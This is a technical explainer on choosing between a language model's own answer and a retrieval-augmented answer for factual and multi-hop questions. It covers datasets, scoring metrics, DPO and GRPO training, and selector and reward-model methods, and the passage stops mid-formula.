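# Rewarding the choice between a language model's own answer and a retrieved one, and the limits of grading only the final answer

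## Two sources of an answer, and how rewards train a model

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer a factual question from two sources. The first is its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which store a great deal of factual information. The second is an outside collection of documents, from which a search system retrieves a few relevant ones and adds them to the model's input. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The two sources often lead to different answers, so researchers use rewards, which are numerical scores for a model's output, to pick the better answer and to train models to make that choice.

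A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires joining two or more facts, or hops, in sequence. For example, answering "In which country was the director of The Fellowship of the Ring born?" takes two hops. The first is that Peter Jackson directed the film, and the second is that he was born in New Zealand.

A model's parametric answer is the one it gives when its input is only the question ("parameters" is another word for weights). If the model learned both facts in training and stored them in its weights, that answer will probably be "New Zealand". The retrieved answer is the one the same model gives when its input also includes fetched documents. Suppose the search returns a page about the film and a biography of J. R. R. Tolkien, who wrote the novel and was born in what is now South Africa. The retrieved answer may then be "South Africa". If the search had found Jackson's biography,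 the answer would more likely have been "New Zealand".

### The retrieval pipeline

The name RAG comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder network turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a second encoder did the same for the question, which served as the query. The retriever then picked the passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with the query's vector, five or ten of them during training. A language model, the generator, received the question joined to the retrieved text and wrote the answer.

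This system correctly answered 44.5% of a set of real search queries, compared with 34.5% for a much larger model that relied on its weights alone. Its operators could also update its knowledge by swapping the document collection, without retraining the model.

A retrieved answer can also draw on the model's own knowledge. Lewis and colleagues' system still got 11.8% right on questions where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. In *RPO*, Yan, Liu and Ling (2025) write the answer without documents as $y_p$, for parametric, and the answer with documents as $y_{n+p}$, because the model can draw on both non-parametric and parametric knowledge.

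Either source can fail. A model's weights store well-known facts more reliably than obscure ones, and the stored facts go out of date. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured the effect of obscurity by testing GPT-3, then a leading model, on questions about subjects ranging from famous to little known. GPT-3 answered about 35% of all the questions correctly from its weights, but only 19% of the 4,000 whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia page views. A much smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, did nearly as well on those 4,000, so GPT-3's larger size helped little with obscure subjects.

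Adding one retrieved paragraph helped overall, turning a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of the questions, but it also turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. Search quality explains most of the difference. The paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped, compared with 14% of the cases where it hurt. These models are several generations old, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as current, but models still fail in the same ways and still have to handle knowledge conflicts, where the parametric answer and the retrieved documents disagree.

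### Marking an answer right or wrong

Comparing answers requires a way to score them. Most experiments use two measures found in *SQuAD* (2016), the Stanford paper that introduced a reading-comprehension test of that name. Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match gives 1 if the model's answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "New Zealand", then "New Zealand." scores 1 because the full stop does not count. "Wellington, New Zealand" scores 0, even though Jackson was born there.

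F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Two of the three words in "Wellington, New Zealand" are in the reference, so its precision is 2/3. Both words of the reference appear in the answer, so its recall is 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, which seems fairer than 0. However, F1 also gives 0.4 to "Papua New Guinea", a wrong answer, because it shares the word "New" with the reference.

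If a question has several reference answers, an answer is scored against the one it matches best. Even so, human answers on the SQuAD test set reached only 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1, mostly because people included or left out inessential words. The GPT-3 experiments above used a looser rule, under which an answer was correct if it contained a reference answer. Because these rules differ, scores from different papers are not always comparable.

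### The question sets

Five collections of questions recur in this field. Two of them consist largely of questions that a single fact or passage can settle.

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) uses queries of eight words or more that several users had typed into Google, such as "what color was john wilkes booth's hair". Annotators received a Wikipedia page from the top search results and marked the passage that answered the query, along with a short answer where there was one ("jet-black"). The original task gives the system the page, but in the open version, which Lewis and colleagues used, the system gets only the question and has to find the evidence itself.

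The GPT-3 results on obscure subjects come from PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions made by putting Wikidata facts into fixed templates. Wikidata is a public database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. One template, "Who was the director of [subject]?", matches the first hop of the Fellowship question. PopQA also includes each subject's Wikipedia page views, so researchers can measure how accuracy changes as subjects become less familiar.

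The other three test multi-hop questions. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write about 113,000 questions, most of them meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. Many require first identifying an intermediate subject, which the researchers call a bridge entity. In "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the bridge entity is Thom Yorke, and in the Fellowship question it is Peter Jackson. Other questions ask for a comparison, such as whether two bands come from the same country. The workers also marked the sentences that support each answer, so a test can check the evidence as well as the answer.

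*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions built from templates and Wikidata triples. Its relations include "director" and "place of birth", so the Fellowship question closely resembles a typical item. Each question comes with the triples that lead to its answer. For questions with a bridge, the opening paragraph must name the bridge entity but not contain the final answer, so that a reader also needs the other paragraph.

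That precaution matters because many HotpotQA questions turned out to have shortcuts. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question that asks which satirical novel the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, so a system can answer without finding out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

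They reason that a system that gets each hop right with probability $p$, independently, completes all $k$ hops with probability $p^k$. At $p = 0.9$ and four hops, that is about 0.66. A system that jumps straight to the last hop succeeds with some probability $r$ that does not shrink as the question gets longer, so the shortcut succeeds more often than the full reasoning whenever $r$ exceeds $p^k$. To lower $r$, Trivedi and colleagues composed questions from single-hop ones and tested each pair by masking the earlier answer in the later question. If a trained model could still answer the later question, they discarded the pair. The resulting dataset, MuSiQue, has 25,000 questions of two to four hops. One asks when Napoleon occupied the city where the mother of the woman who introduced the Louis XVI style at court died. The answers to its four hops are Marie Antoinette, Maria Theresa, Vienna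 and 1805. A model limited to single-hop reasoning scored 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on the earlier datasets.

### From preferences to training

A reward can come from a rule, such as exact match, or from a reward model, which is trained to score answers or steps. Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same question, with one marked as better. For the Fellowship question, a pair could be "New Zealand" and "South Africa", with "New Zealand" marked as better.

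*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. If "New Zealand" scores 2 and "South Africa" scores 0, the probability that the judge prefers "New Zealand" is about 0.88. If the scores are equal, it is 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to a frozen earlier copy of itself, called the reference model, because the scores become unreliable for text unlike anything the reward model saw in training.

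Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r(x,y)$, one can write down the language model that best balances reward against the penalty. Turning that formula round expresses the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

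The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to compute. But it depends only on the input $x$, so when two answers share the same input, subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as it can:

$$\mathrm{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_w - m_l)\big), \qquad m_w = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad m_l = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

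This is the loss for one preference pair, and training minimizes its average over all the pairs. The input is $x$, the preferred answer is $y_w$, and the less preferred answer is $y_l$. The terms $m_w$ and $m_l$ measure how far each answer's probability has moved from its probability under the reference model. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference model.

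At the start, the two models are usually identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of "New Zealand" and halves that of "South Africa", the loss falls to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get more weight in each update, and Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

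DPO in this form learns from a fixed stock of pairs. Reinforcement learning draws fresh answers from the model as it changes, and much recent work does so with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. For each question the model makes several attempts, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. As *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the method then computes an advantage for each one, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

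$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts. Suppose that one of four attempts at the Fellowship question gives "New Zealand" and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempt more probable and those of the others less so. Every token in an attempt receives the same value, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing about which attempt was better. GRPO compares an attempt only with others at the same question, which is why, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people often run it with far more attempts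 per question than other methods.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method GRPO is based on, also trains a value function to predict future reward. It uses these predictions, instead of the group's mean, to judge whether an attempt went better than expected.

Both methods can train a search agent, a language model that alternates between reasoning and search queries until it gives an answer. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built one in *Search-R1*. It could handle the Fellowship question by searching for the film's director, receiving a passage that names Peter Jackson, searching for his birthplace and then answering. The whole sequence of reasoning, queries, retrieved documents and final answer is called a trajectory. Jin and colleagues left the retrieved text out of the loss so that the model would be trained only on tokens it had produced.

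A final-answer reward, also called an outcome reward, depends only on a trajectory's final answer. A step reward, also called a process reward, is given for a single reasoning or search step. Jin and colleagues used exact match on the final answer, while Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, scored individual queries, pieces of extracted evidence and answers. GRPO can use either kind. With step rewards, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from the steps that follow, so tokens in different parts of one trajectory can have different advantages (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025).

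## Choosing between two finished answers

A score can be useful even when nothing is trained. In the simplest case, a model with frozen weights answers a question twice, once from those weights (the parametric answer) and once with retrieved documents (the retrieved answer). A chooser then returns the answer with the better score. It cannot search again, combine the two answers or write a third.

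### Four cases and the oracle chooser

Every question then falls into one of four cases. The table below gives an example of each for the Fellowship question, along with the share of questions in each case for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 2,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. The shares follow from figures that *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) reports for five retrieved passages per question. One experiment searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The other searched only a small pool of passages supplied with each question, which usually contained the answer.

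| Case | Parametric answer | Retrieved answer | Wikipedia search | Small pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right ($a$) | New Zealand | New Zealand | 40.9% | 50.4% |
| Only the parametric answer right ($b$) | New Zealand | South Africa | 13.2% | 3.7% |
| Only the retrieved answer right ($c$) | Australia | New Zealand | 14.7% | 33.7% |
| Both wrong ($d$) | Australia | South Africa | 31.2% | 12.2% |

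A system that always gives the parametric answer has accuracy $a + b$, and one that always gives the retrieved answer has accuracy $a + c$. The oracle chooser, an imaginary selector that always picks the better answer, is right whenever at least one of the two is right:

$$A_{\mathrm{oracle}} = a + b + c = 1 - d$$

It therefore beats the parametric answers by $c$ and the retrieved answers by $b$, so its lead over the better of the two is $\min(b, c)$. Dong and colleagues prove this and extend it to F1, replacing $b$ and $c$ with the average F1 that retrieval loses and gains, respectively.

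Choosing between the two answers helps most when retrieval corrects many wrong answers and also makes many right ones wrong. With the Wikipedia search, retrieval raised accuracy only from 54.1% to 55.5%, but the two sources succeed on different questions, so a perfect chooser would reach 68.8%. With the small pools, the retrieved answers are already right 84.1% of the time, and a perfect chooser would reach only 87.8%. In the GPT-3 experiment on PopQA, a perfect chooser could have added 10 points to the accuracy of always retrieving.

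### Deciding before the search

A system can also decide in advance whether to search at all. Skipping a search saves time, but the system has to decide without seeing the documents or the answer they would lead to. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, write the condition for searching as

$$P_{\mathrm{ret}} \cdot P_{\mathrm{gen}} > P_{\mathrm{param}}$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{param}}$ is the probability that the parametric answer is right, $P_{\mathrm{ret}}$ is the probability that the search finds the right passages, and $P_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the probability that the model answers correctly once it has them. If the search succeeds 70% of the time and the model then answers correctly 80% of the time, the product is 0.56, so searching makes sense only if the model's chance of being right on its own is below 56%. The condition assumes that a failed search always leads to a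 wrong answer, but a model can sometimes still answer correctly from its weights.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a single question, so Chen and colleagues use the model's uncertainty as a stand-in. The model first writes a parametric answer, and the system searches if the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.001, the system searched for 92.4% of the questions in five collections with a 7-billion-parameter model and 83.5% with a 72-billion-parameter model. Exact match for the smaller model was 37.9%, compared with 35.8% when the system searched for every question. Some of that gain may come from also searching with a passage that the model had written. Asking a model directly whether it needed a search worked badly, with the 7-billion-parameter model requesting one for only 0.1% of questions.

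The wording of a question gives little indication of whether retrieval will help. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested three statistics of a question's words, such as how rare they are in the document collection, and found correlations of only about 0 to 0.1 with the benefit of retrieval. A chooser that waits for both answers requires the system to generate both, but it has much more information to use.

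### How often retrieval hurts

Dado and colleagues define the gain from retrieval as

$$\mathrm{Gain} = \log \frac{Q(y_r) + \epsilon}{Q(y_p) + \epsilon}$$

where $y_r$ is the retrieved answer, $y_p$ is the parametric answer, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $Q$ is a measure of how well an answer's meaning matches the reference answer. The average gain was positive on all three question sets they tried, but more than 30% of HotpotQA questions had a negative gain.

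Dong and colleagues found that retrieval turned a right answer wrong on 8% to 16% of questions with the Wikipedia search, and on 2% to 4% with the small pools. These rates are lower than 30% because the gain can be negative even when both answers are correct. For example, if $Q$ falls from 0.80 to 0.76, the gain is about −0.05.

Retrieval can also lower a model's overall accuracy. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a passage with each question from Natural Questions, and its accuracy fell from 42.7% to 32.5%. Of the wrong answers, 45.1% appeared word for word in the passage. But in another of their experiments, which used three passages from a Wikipedia search and scored answers by exact match, retrieval raised the same model's score on Natural Questions from 17.6% to 37.1%. Whether retrieval hurts depends on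 the passages and the scoring rule as well as the model.

### Which source a model follows by itself

A separate chooser can help because models without special training are unreliable at settling conflicts between their own answers and the documents in their input. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 facts from PopQA, each contradicted by a one-sentence document, such as one that names the wrong director of a film. The models were Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, whose weights anyone can download, and three closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

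When the document came straight before the question, four of the five models gave its false answer at least 94% of the time, for famous and obscure subjects alike. The fifth, Llama, gave it for 95% of the most obscure subjects and 72% of the most famous. The models gave the false answer less often when they had already answered from memory in an earlier turn of the conversation. GPT-5.5 then followed the document on 95% of obscure subjects and 71% of famous ones, and DeepSeek followed it on 64% of obscure subjects and 43% of famous ones. Gemini's rate barely changed.

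The instruction had the biggest effect on which answer the models gave. Under instructions to use only the document, all five gave the document's answer almost every time. Under instructions to use their own knowledge, with the same document still in context, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. Changing the prompt can switch a model from one source's answer to the other's, regardless of which is correct.

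These percentages measure which source a model follows, not how often it is right. The models' own answers were correct on 40% to 62% of the questions, so a false document often replaced an answer that was already wrong. The documents were also artificial, and most were about films, books and other creative works.

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) took into account whether a model was right before it saw any evidence. They had seven models judge claims several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident about a claim if its verdict never changed. They then gave each model accurate evidence where it had been wrong and false evidence where it had been right.

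Given accurate evidence, DeepSeek-v3 corrected 41% of its confident errors and 67% of its uncertain ones. Given false evidence, it kept 72% of its confident correct verdicts and 44% of its uncertain ones. Confidence made the model less likely to change its verdict in both cases, which helps only when the confidence is justified. Llama3-8B did worse. False evidence overturned 70% of its confident correct verdicts, while accurate evidence corrected only 31% of its confident errors.

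### TrustMargin

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, choose between the finished answers using only the frozen model's own probabilities. Their method runs each answer through the model and reads off the probability of every token, without generating new text. It then averages the log-probabilities over the answer's length $|y|$, because a long answer would otherwise score lower just for having more tokens. It does this with three different inputs:

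$$\ell_{q}(y) = \frac{\log \pi(y \mid q)}{|y|}, \qquad \ell_{qD}(y) = \frac{\log \pi(y \mid q, D)}{|y|}, \qquad \ell_{D}(y) = \frac{\log \pi(y \mid D)}{|y|}$$

The first input is the question $q$ alone, the second is the question with the retrieved documents $D$, and the third is the documents without the question. From these likelihoods the method computes two margins. The prior margin compares the two answers when the model sees only the question:

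$$M_{\mathrm{prior}} = \ell_q(y_r) - \ell_q(y_p)$$

The value is usually negative because the parametric answer is what the model wrote in response to that same input. A strongly negative value means the model assigns the retrieved answer a very low probability without the documents.

The binding margin compares how much each answer gains when the question joins the documents:

$$M_{\mathrm{bind}} = \big[\ell_{qD}(y_r) - \ell_D(y_r)\big] - \big[\ell_{qD}(y_p) - \ell_D(y_p)\big]$$

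A name that appears all over the documents may be likely whatever the question is. Subtracting $\ell_D$ removes that advantage and leaves the support that depends on the question. The final score is

$$M = M_{\mathrm{prior}} + 0.5\, M_{\mathrm{bind}}$$

and the method picks the retrieved answer if $M$ is greater than −1.5. Otherwise it keeps the parametric one.

For the Fellowship question, the parametric answer is "New Zealand" and the retrieved answer is "South Africa". Suppose that with the question alone their likelihoods are −0.5 and −2.5, or typical token probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.08. The prior margin is then −2.0. Suppose also that adding the question to the documents raises "South Africa" from −1.9 to −0.4, a gain of 1.5, and "New Zealand" from −2.0 to −1.6, a gain of 0.4. The binding margin is 1.1, and the score is −2.0 + 0.5 × 1.1 = −1.45. This is just above the threshold,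 so the retrieved answer is selected.

Now suppose the documents alone had given "South Africa" a likelihood of −0.9. Its gain from the question would be only 0.5, the binding margin would be 0.1, and the score would be −1.95, so the method would keep "New Zealand". With a prior margin of −2.0, the method chooses the retrieved answer only if the binding margin exceeds 1.0.

The method picks the wrong answer in the first version, and this could easily happen in practice. A biography of Tolkien contains many possible answers, and "South Africa" stands out only once the question asks for a country of birth. The binding margin rewards an answer that fits the question and the documents together, but it does not measure whether the documents are about the right person. Distinguishing a supported answer from a true one requires a different kind of score, which the next section describes.

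Xu and colleagues' threshold is negative, so it favours retrieval, although they describe it as conservative. If both margins are zero, the method chooses the retrieved answer. Some such allowance is necessary because the prior margin nearly always counts against the retrieved answer.

They tested the method on 2WikiMultiHopQA and on ComplexWebQuestions, a set of harder web questions, with 20 Wikipedia passages per question. The passages came from BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The table shows average F1 on the two sets for three Llama models. The last column is the share of the oracle gap that the method recovered. The oracle gap is the oracle chooser's score minus the score of the better single source.

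| Model | Parametric | Retrieved | TrustMargin | Oracle chooser | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 24.82 | 26.20 | 28.95 | 37.25 | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 31.55 | 27.73 | 35.51 | 42.24 | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 37.25 | 36.28 | 42.61 | 50.23 | 41.3% |

Retrieval affected the 8B model differently on the two question sets, which the averages don't show. It raised F1 from 31.0 to 34.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA but lowered it from 43.5 to 38.3 on ComplexWebQuestions. TrustMargin scored higher than either source on both sets, with F1 of 39.5 and 45.7 respectively. Removing the prior margin lowered average F1 by 3.6 points, and removing the binding margin lowered it by 2.2.

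The method is only moderately good at choosing the better answer to individual questions. With the 8B model, it picked the retrieved answer in 76% of the cases where that answer was better, and the parametric answer in 60% of the cases where that one was better. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time in both cases. The method also needs two answers that differ substantially. When Xu and colleagues added it to a system that alternates searching with reasoning, F1 rose by 6.1 points. When they added it to a system whose answers were close to the parametric ones, F1 stayed about the same.

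TrustMargin needs no training, but it is slow. The 8B model took 0.22 seconds per question for the parametric answer and 1.00 second for the retrieved one, while the full procedure took 4.63 seconds. The procedure scores each of the two answers with three different inputs, and four of these six scoring runs include all 20 passages. Chen and colleagues' method, which decides before the search, took 0.78 seconds on the same questions and reached an average F1 of 37.7, about 5 points lower than TrustMargin.

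Sun and colleagues propose another chooser that needs no training of the model and relies on how stable the model's verdicts are. It runs the model five times without evidence and five times with it, recording the probability of "True" each time. It measures the instability of each set by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which here is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the separate entropies. Identical probabilities give a divergence of 0, while an even split between 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 0.53. The chooser keeps the verdict made without evidence only if its divergence is lower by at least a set amount, between 0.06 and 0.08. When accurate and false evidence were equally common, this method had the highest accuracy of nine for four of six models. Its accuracy was still only 57% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

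### Trained selectors

A selector can also learn from examples which answer tends to be better. Dado and colleagues trained ModernBERT-large, a small language model, on 24,000 questions from each collection. It takes the question, both finished answers and five retrieved passages, and predicts the gain from using the retrieved answer. If the predicted gain is positive, the system gives the retrieved answer.

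With BM25 as the search method, this selector closed 22% to 84% of the gap between always using the retrieved answer and the oracle chooser, depending on the model, the question set and the quality measure. With a stronger search method, the range was −6% to 82%, so in one configuration it was slightly worse than always using the retrieved answer.

Some of these percentages overstate how much the selector helped, because retrieval was not always the better source. For Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with BM25, average quality on one measure was 0.439 for the parametric answers, 0.329 for the retrieved ones, 0.451 for the selector's choices and 0.538 for the oracle chooser's. The selector did only slightly better than a system that never searched would have done, closing 58% of the gap between the retrieved answers and the oracle chooser but only 12% of the gap between the parametric answers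 and the oracle chooser.

The results also depend on the quality measure, because Dado and colleagues tested each selector on the measure used to train it. On TriviaQA, a selector for the model Falcon3-10B closed 79% of the distance by that measure, but only 17% when GPT-4o judged the answers. The corresponding selector for HotpotQA did worse than always using the retrieved answer when GPT-4o was the judge.

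Their other selector, the Internal Prober, chooses before either answer is written. It uses the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing an input, from one pass over the question alone and another over the question with the passages. From each pass, the prober predicts how good the resulting answer would be, and the system writes only the more promising one. This cut the computation used to generate tokens by 82% to 95% compared with writing both answers first.

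The prober usually recovered less than the selector that reads both full answers, as scored by the measures used in training. When GPT-4o judged the answers, the prober mostly did better, closing 5% to 32% of the distance, compared with −19% to 27% for the selector. Dado and colleagues suggest that the prober generalises better because it was trained on three quality measures at once. Its predictions became nearly as accurate as the selector's when the model wrote the first eight tokens of each answer before probing. The prober needs access to a model's internals, so it can't be used with models that are available only through a company's interface.

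Liu and colleagues use a model's activations after it has written an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Their detector combines the outputs of one layer, the token probabilities, the contribution of each layer and the pattern of attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a test on six question sets with passages from a real search, it scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time.

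They used the detector to control a search system. If the parametric answer scores at least 0.6, the system returns it without searching. Otherwise it retrieves three passages and answers again, for up to four rounds. It stops when an answer reaches 0.6, and if none does, it returns the one with the highest score. For example, when asked what gemstone the Moonstone is in Wilkie Collins's novel, Qwen3.5-9B first answered "Moonstone", which scored 0.57. With retrieved passages it answered "Diamond", which scored 0.90 and was correct.

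Average exact match over the six sets was 40.8%, compared with 37.0% for a single search on every question and 23.9% for no search. The system generated 3.56 answers per question on average. Part of the improvement probably comes from the additional documents rather than better choosing, because each round brings in passages the model has not seen.

Even activations can mislead when a wrong answer appears in the documents. The detector's attention signals respond to whether an answer appears word for word in the passage. Liu and colleagues looked at wrong answers that appeared this way and found that when the attention signals changed the detector's decision, they almost always changed it for the worse.

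### When choosing stops paying

The chooser that needs the least computation uses only the parametric answer to decide. It keeps that answer if the model is confident and uses the retrieved one otherwise, so it can skip the search for confident answers. Dong and colleagues tested this approach in seven settings, measuring confidence by the average log-probability of the parametric answer's tokens. They compared it with the best policy that does not depend on the question, such as always reading one passage, under the same limit on the average number of passages.

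At a limit of two passages per question, confidence added 5.1 points of accuracy for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with the Wikipedia search. With the small pools it added at most 1.1 points, which fits the calculation above, since retrieval from those pools spoils few answers. Confidence was also a better guide to whether to retrieve than to how many passages to retrieve. Among questions where the first passage changed the result, confidence was lower for rescued answers than for spoiled ones 63% to 74% of the time. For the step from one passage to five, this was true 44% to 58% of the time, which is roughly chance.

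The comparison changes again when it includes the time to write the parametric answer. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B took 107 milliseconds to write that answer, while searching Wikipedia and answering with one passage took 132. Because the system writes a parametric answer for every question, it is faster than always searching only if it skips the search for more than 107/132, or 81%, of questions. If the alternative is to read five passages, which takes 201 milliseconds, it has to skip more than 53%.

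When Dong and colleagues gave both approaches the same average time, using confidence still produced a gain in three of the seven settings. All three used the Wikipedia search, and the gains were 4.4, 3.2 and 1.0 points at the two-passage limit. The 3.2-point gain, for the larger Qwen3-32B on Natural Questions, also depended on a lenient scoring rule that accepts any answer containing the reference. Before the adjustment for time, the gain in that setting was 3.5 points under the lenient rule and 0.4 under F1. A chooser that always needs both finished answers never skips a search, so only better accuracy can justify the extra time it takes.

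When both answers are wrong, choosing between them cannot produce a correct one. Both were wrong on 31.2% of the questions in the Wikipedia experiment with Qwen3-8B. Sun and colleagues excluded such cases from their tests, so their results apply only where one of the sources is right. Getting these questions right requires new answers, either from a better search or from training the model itself.

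A chooser whose scores are probabilities can at least warn the user when both answers are probably wrong. Qwen3.5-9B was asked which vegetable has varieties called Arctic King, Saladin and Tom Thumb. Its parametric answer was "Onions" and its retrieved answer was "Cauliflower", but the correct answer is lettuce. Liu and colleagues' detector gave "Onions" a 0.26 probability of being correct and "Cauliflower" 0.01, so the system could return "Onions" with a warning that it was probably wrong.

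## Reward models that separate support from truth

TrustMargin could pick "South Africa" for the Fellowship question because it only measures how well an answer fits the question and the documents. A reward model that compares a language model's own answer with a retrieved one has to judge both faithfulness and correctness. A statement is faithful if it agrees with the documents it is supposed to rest on, even if they are wrong, and correct if it agrees with the facts.

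Suppose the search returns a page that wrongly gives Peter Jackson's birthplace as Australia. The retrieved answer, "Australia", is faithful but incorrect, while the parametric answer, "New Zealand", is correct but unfaithful. "South Africa" would be neither faithful nor correct, because it comes from a document about Tolkien. A careful faithfulness check would therefore reject "South Africa" but approve "Australia".

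Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, give a real case of each combination, taken from answers to search queries:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Vodka can reach 96% alcohol. The documents give the same figure. | A seller who fails to deliver owes three to ten times the price under China's E-Commerce Law. The documents make this claim, but the law sets no such ratio. |
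| **Unfaithful** | Ham sausage has about 212 kcal per 100 grams. No document gives the figure, but it is about right. | Sketching a cube teaches students to combine square and round forms. The documents don't support this, and it is wrong. |

### Why faithfulness alone favours the documents

In a knowledge conflict, the parametric answer disagrees with the documents by definition, so it cannot be faithful to them. The retrieved answer is faithful as long as the model read the documents properly. A judge that rewards only faithfulness will therefore pick the retrieved answer in every such conflict, even when the documents are wrong. It can outperform a system that always uses the retrieved answer only by catching cases where the model misread the documents.

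Some reward models have this preference written into their instructions. *RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to compare pairs of answers on hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and attribution, with the most weight on the first two. Its definition of hallucination requires a model to follow the documents whenever they contradict what it learned in training. This rule is sensible for two of the three tasks, summarizing news articles and describing a restaurant from a database record, because the supplied text is the subject of the answer. The third task is answering questions from web pages, and there the rule can reward a model for repeating a page's mistake.

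### The Thinking-supervised Reward Model

Ma and colleagues built a judge that assesses faithfulness first and then correctness. They motivate it with the question "When was the novel 1984 written?" The retrieved document correctly gives 1949 as the year of publication, but the answer given is that George Orwell wrote the book in 1949, when he wrote it in 1948. The mistake was to treat the publication date as the date of writing, but a reward model trained only on the label "incorrect" could learn to treat the document as false. Faithfulness can also be hard to label, since a strict reader could say that the document never supported this answer.

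Their Thinking-supervised Reward Model (TRM) receives a question, the retrieved documents and an answer split into numbered sentences. For each sentence it writes a faithfulness score of 0 or 1, then a short reason, then a correctness score of 0 or 1. Because the correctness score comes last, it can depend on the faithfulness score and the reason. For the sentence about the E-Commerce Law, the TRM gave a faithfulness score of 1, wrote that the law does not specify a ratio, and gave a correctness score of 0.

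The data came from 2,133 queries to a commercial search engine run by the Chinese company Tencent, with 8,648 answers containing 93,322 sentences. Ma and colleagues used 1,919 of the queries for training and the other 214 for testing. One group of annotators marked whether each sentence was faithful to the documents. A second annotator saw that mark, checked the facts with web searches and reference works, and recorded whether the sentence was correct, with a brief reason. The annotators judged 86.86% of the sentences correct.

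Ma and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reproduce these annotations. They then continued with GRPO, using a reward for each sentence of

$$r = c + 0.5 f$$

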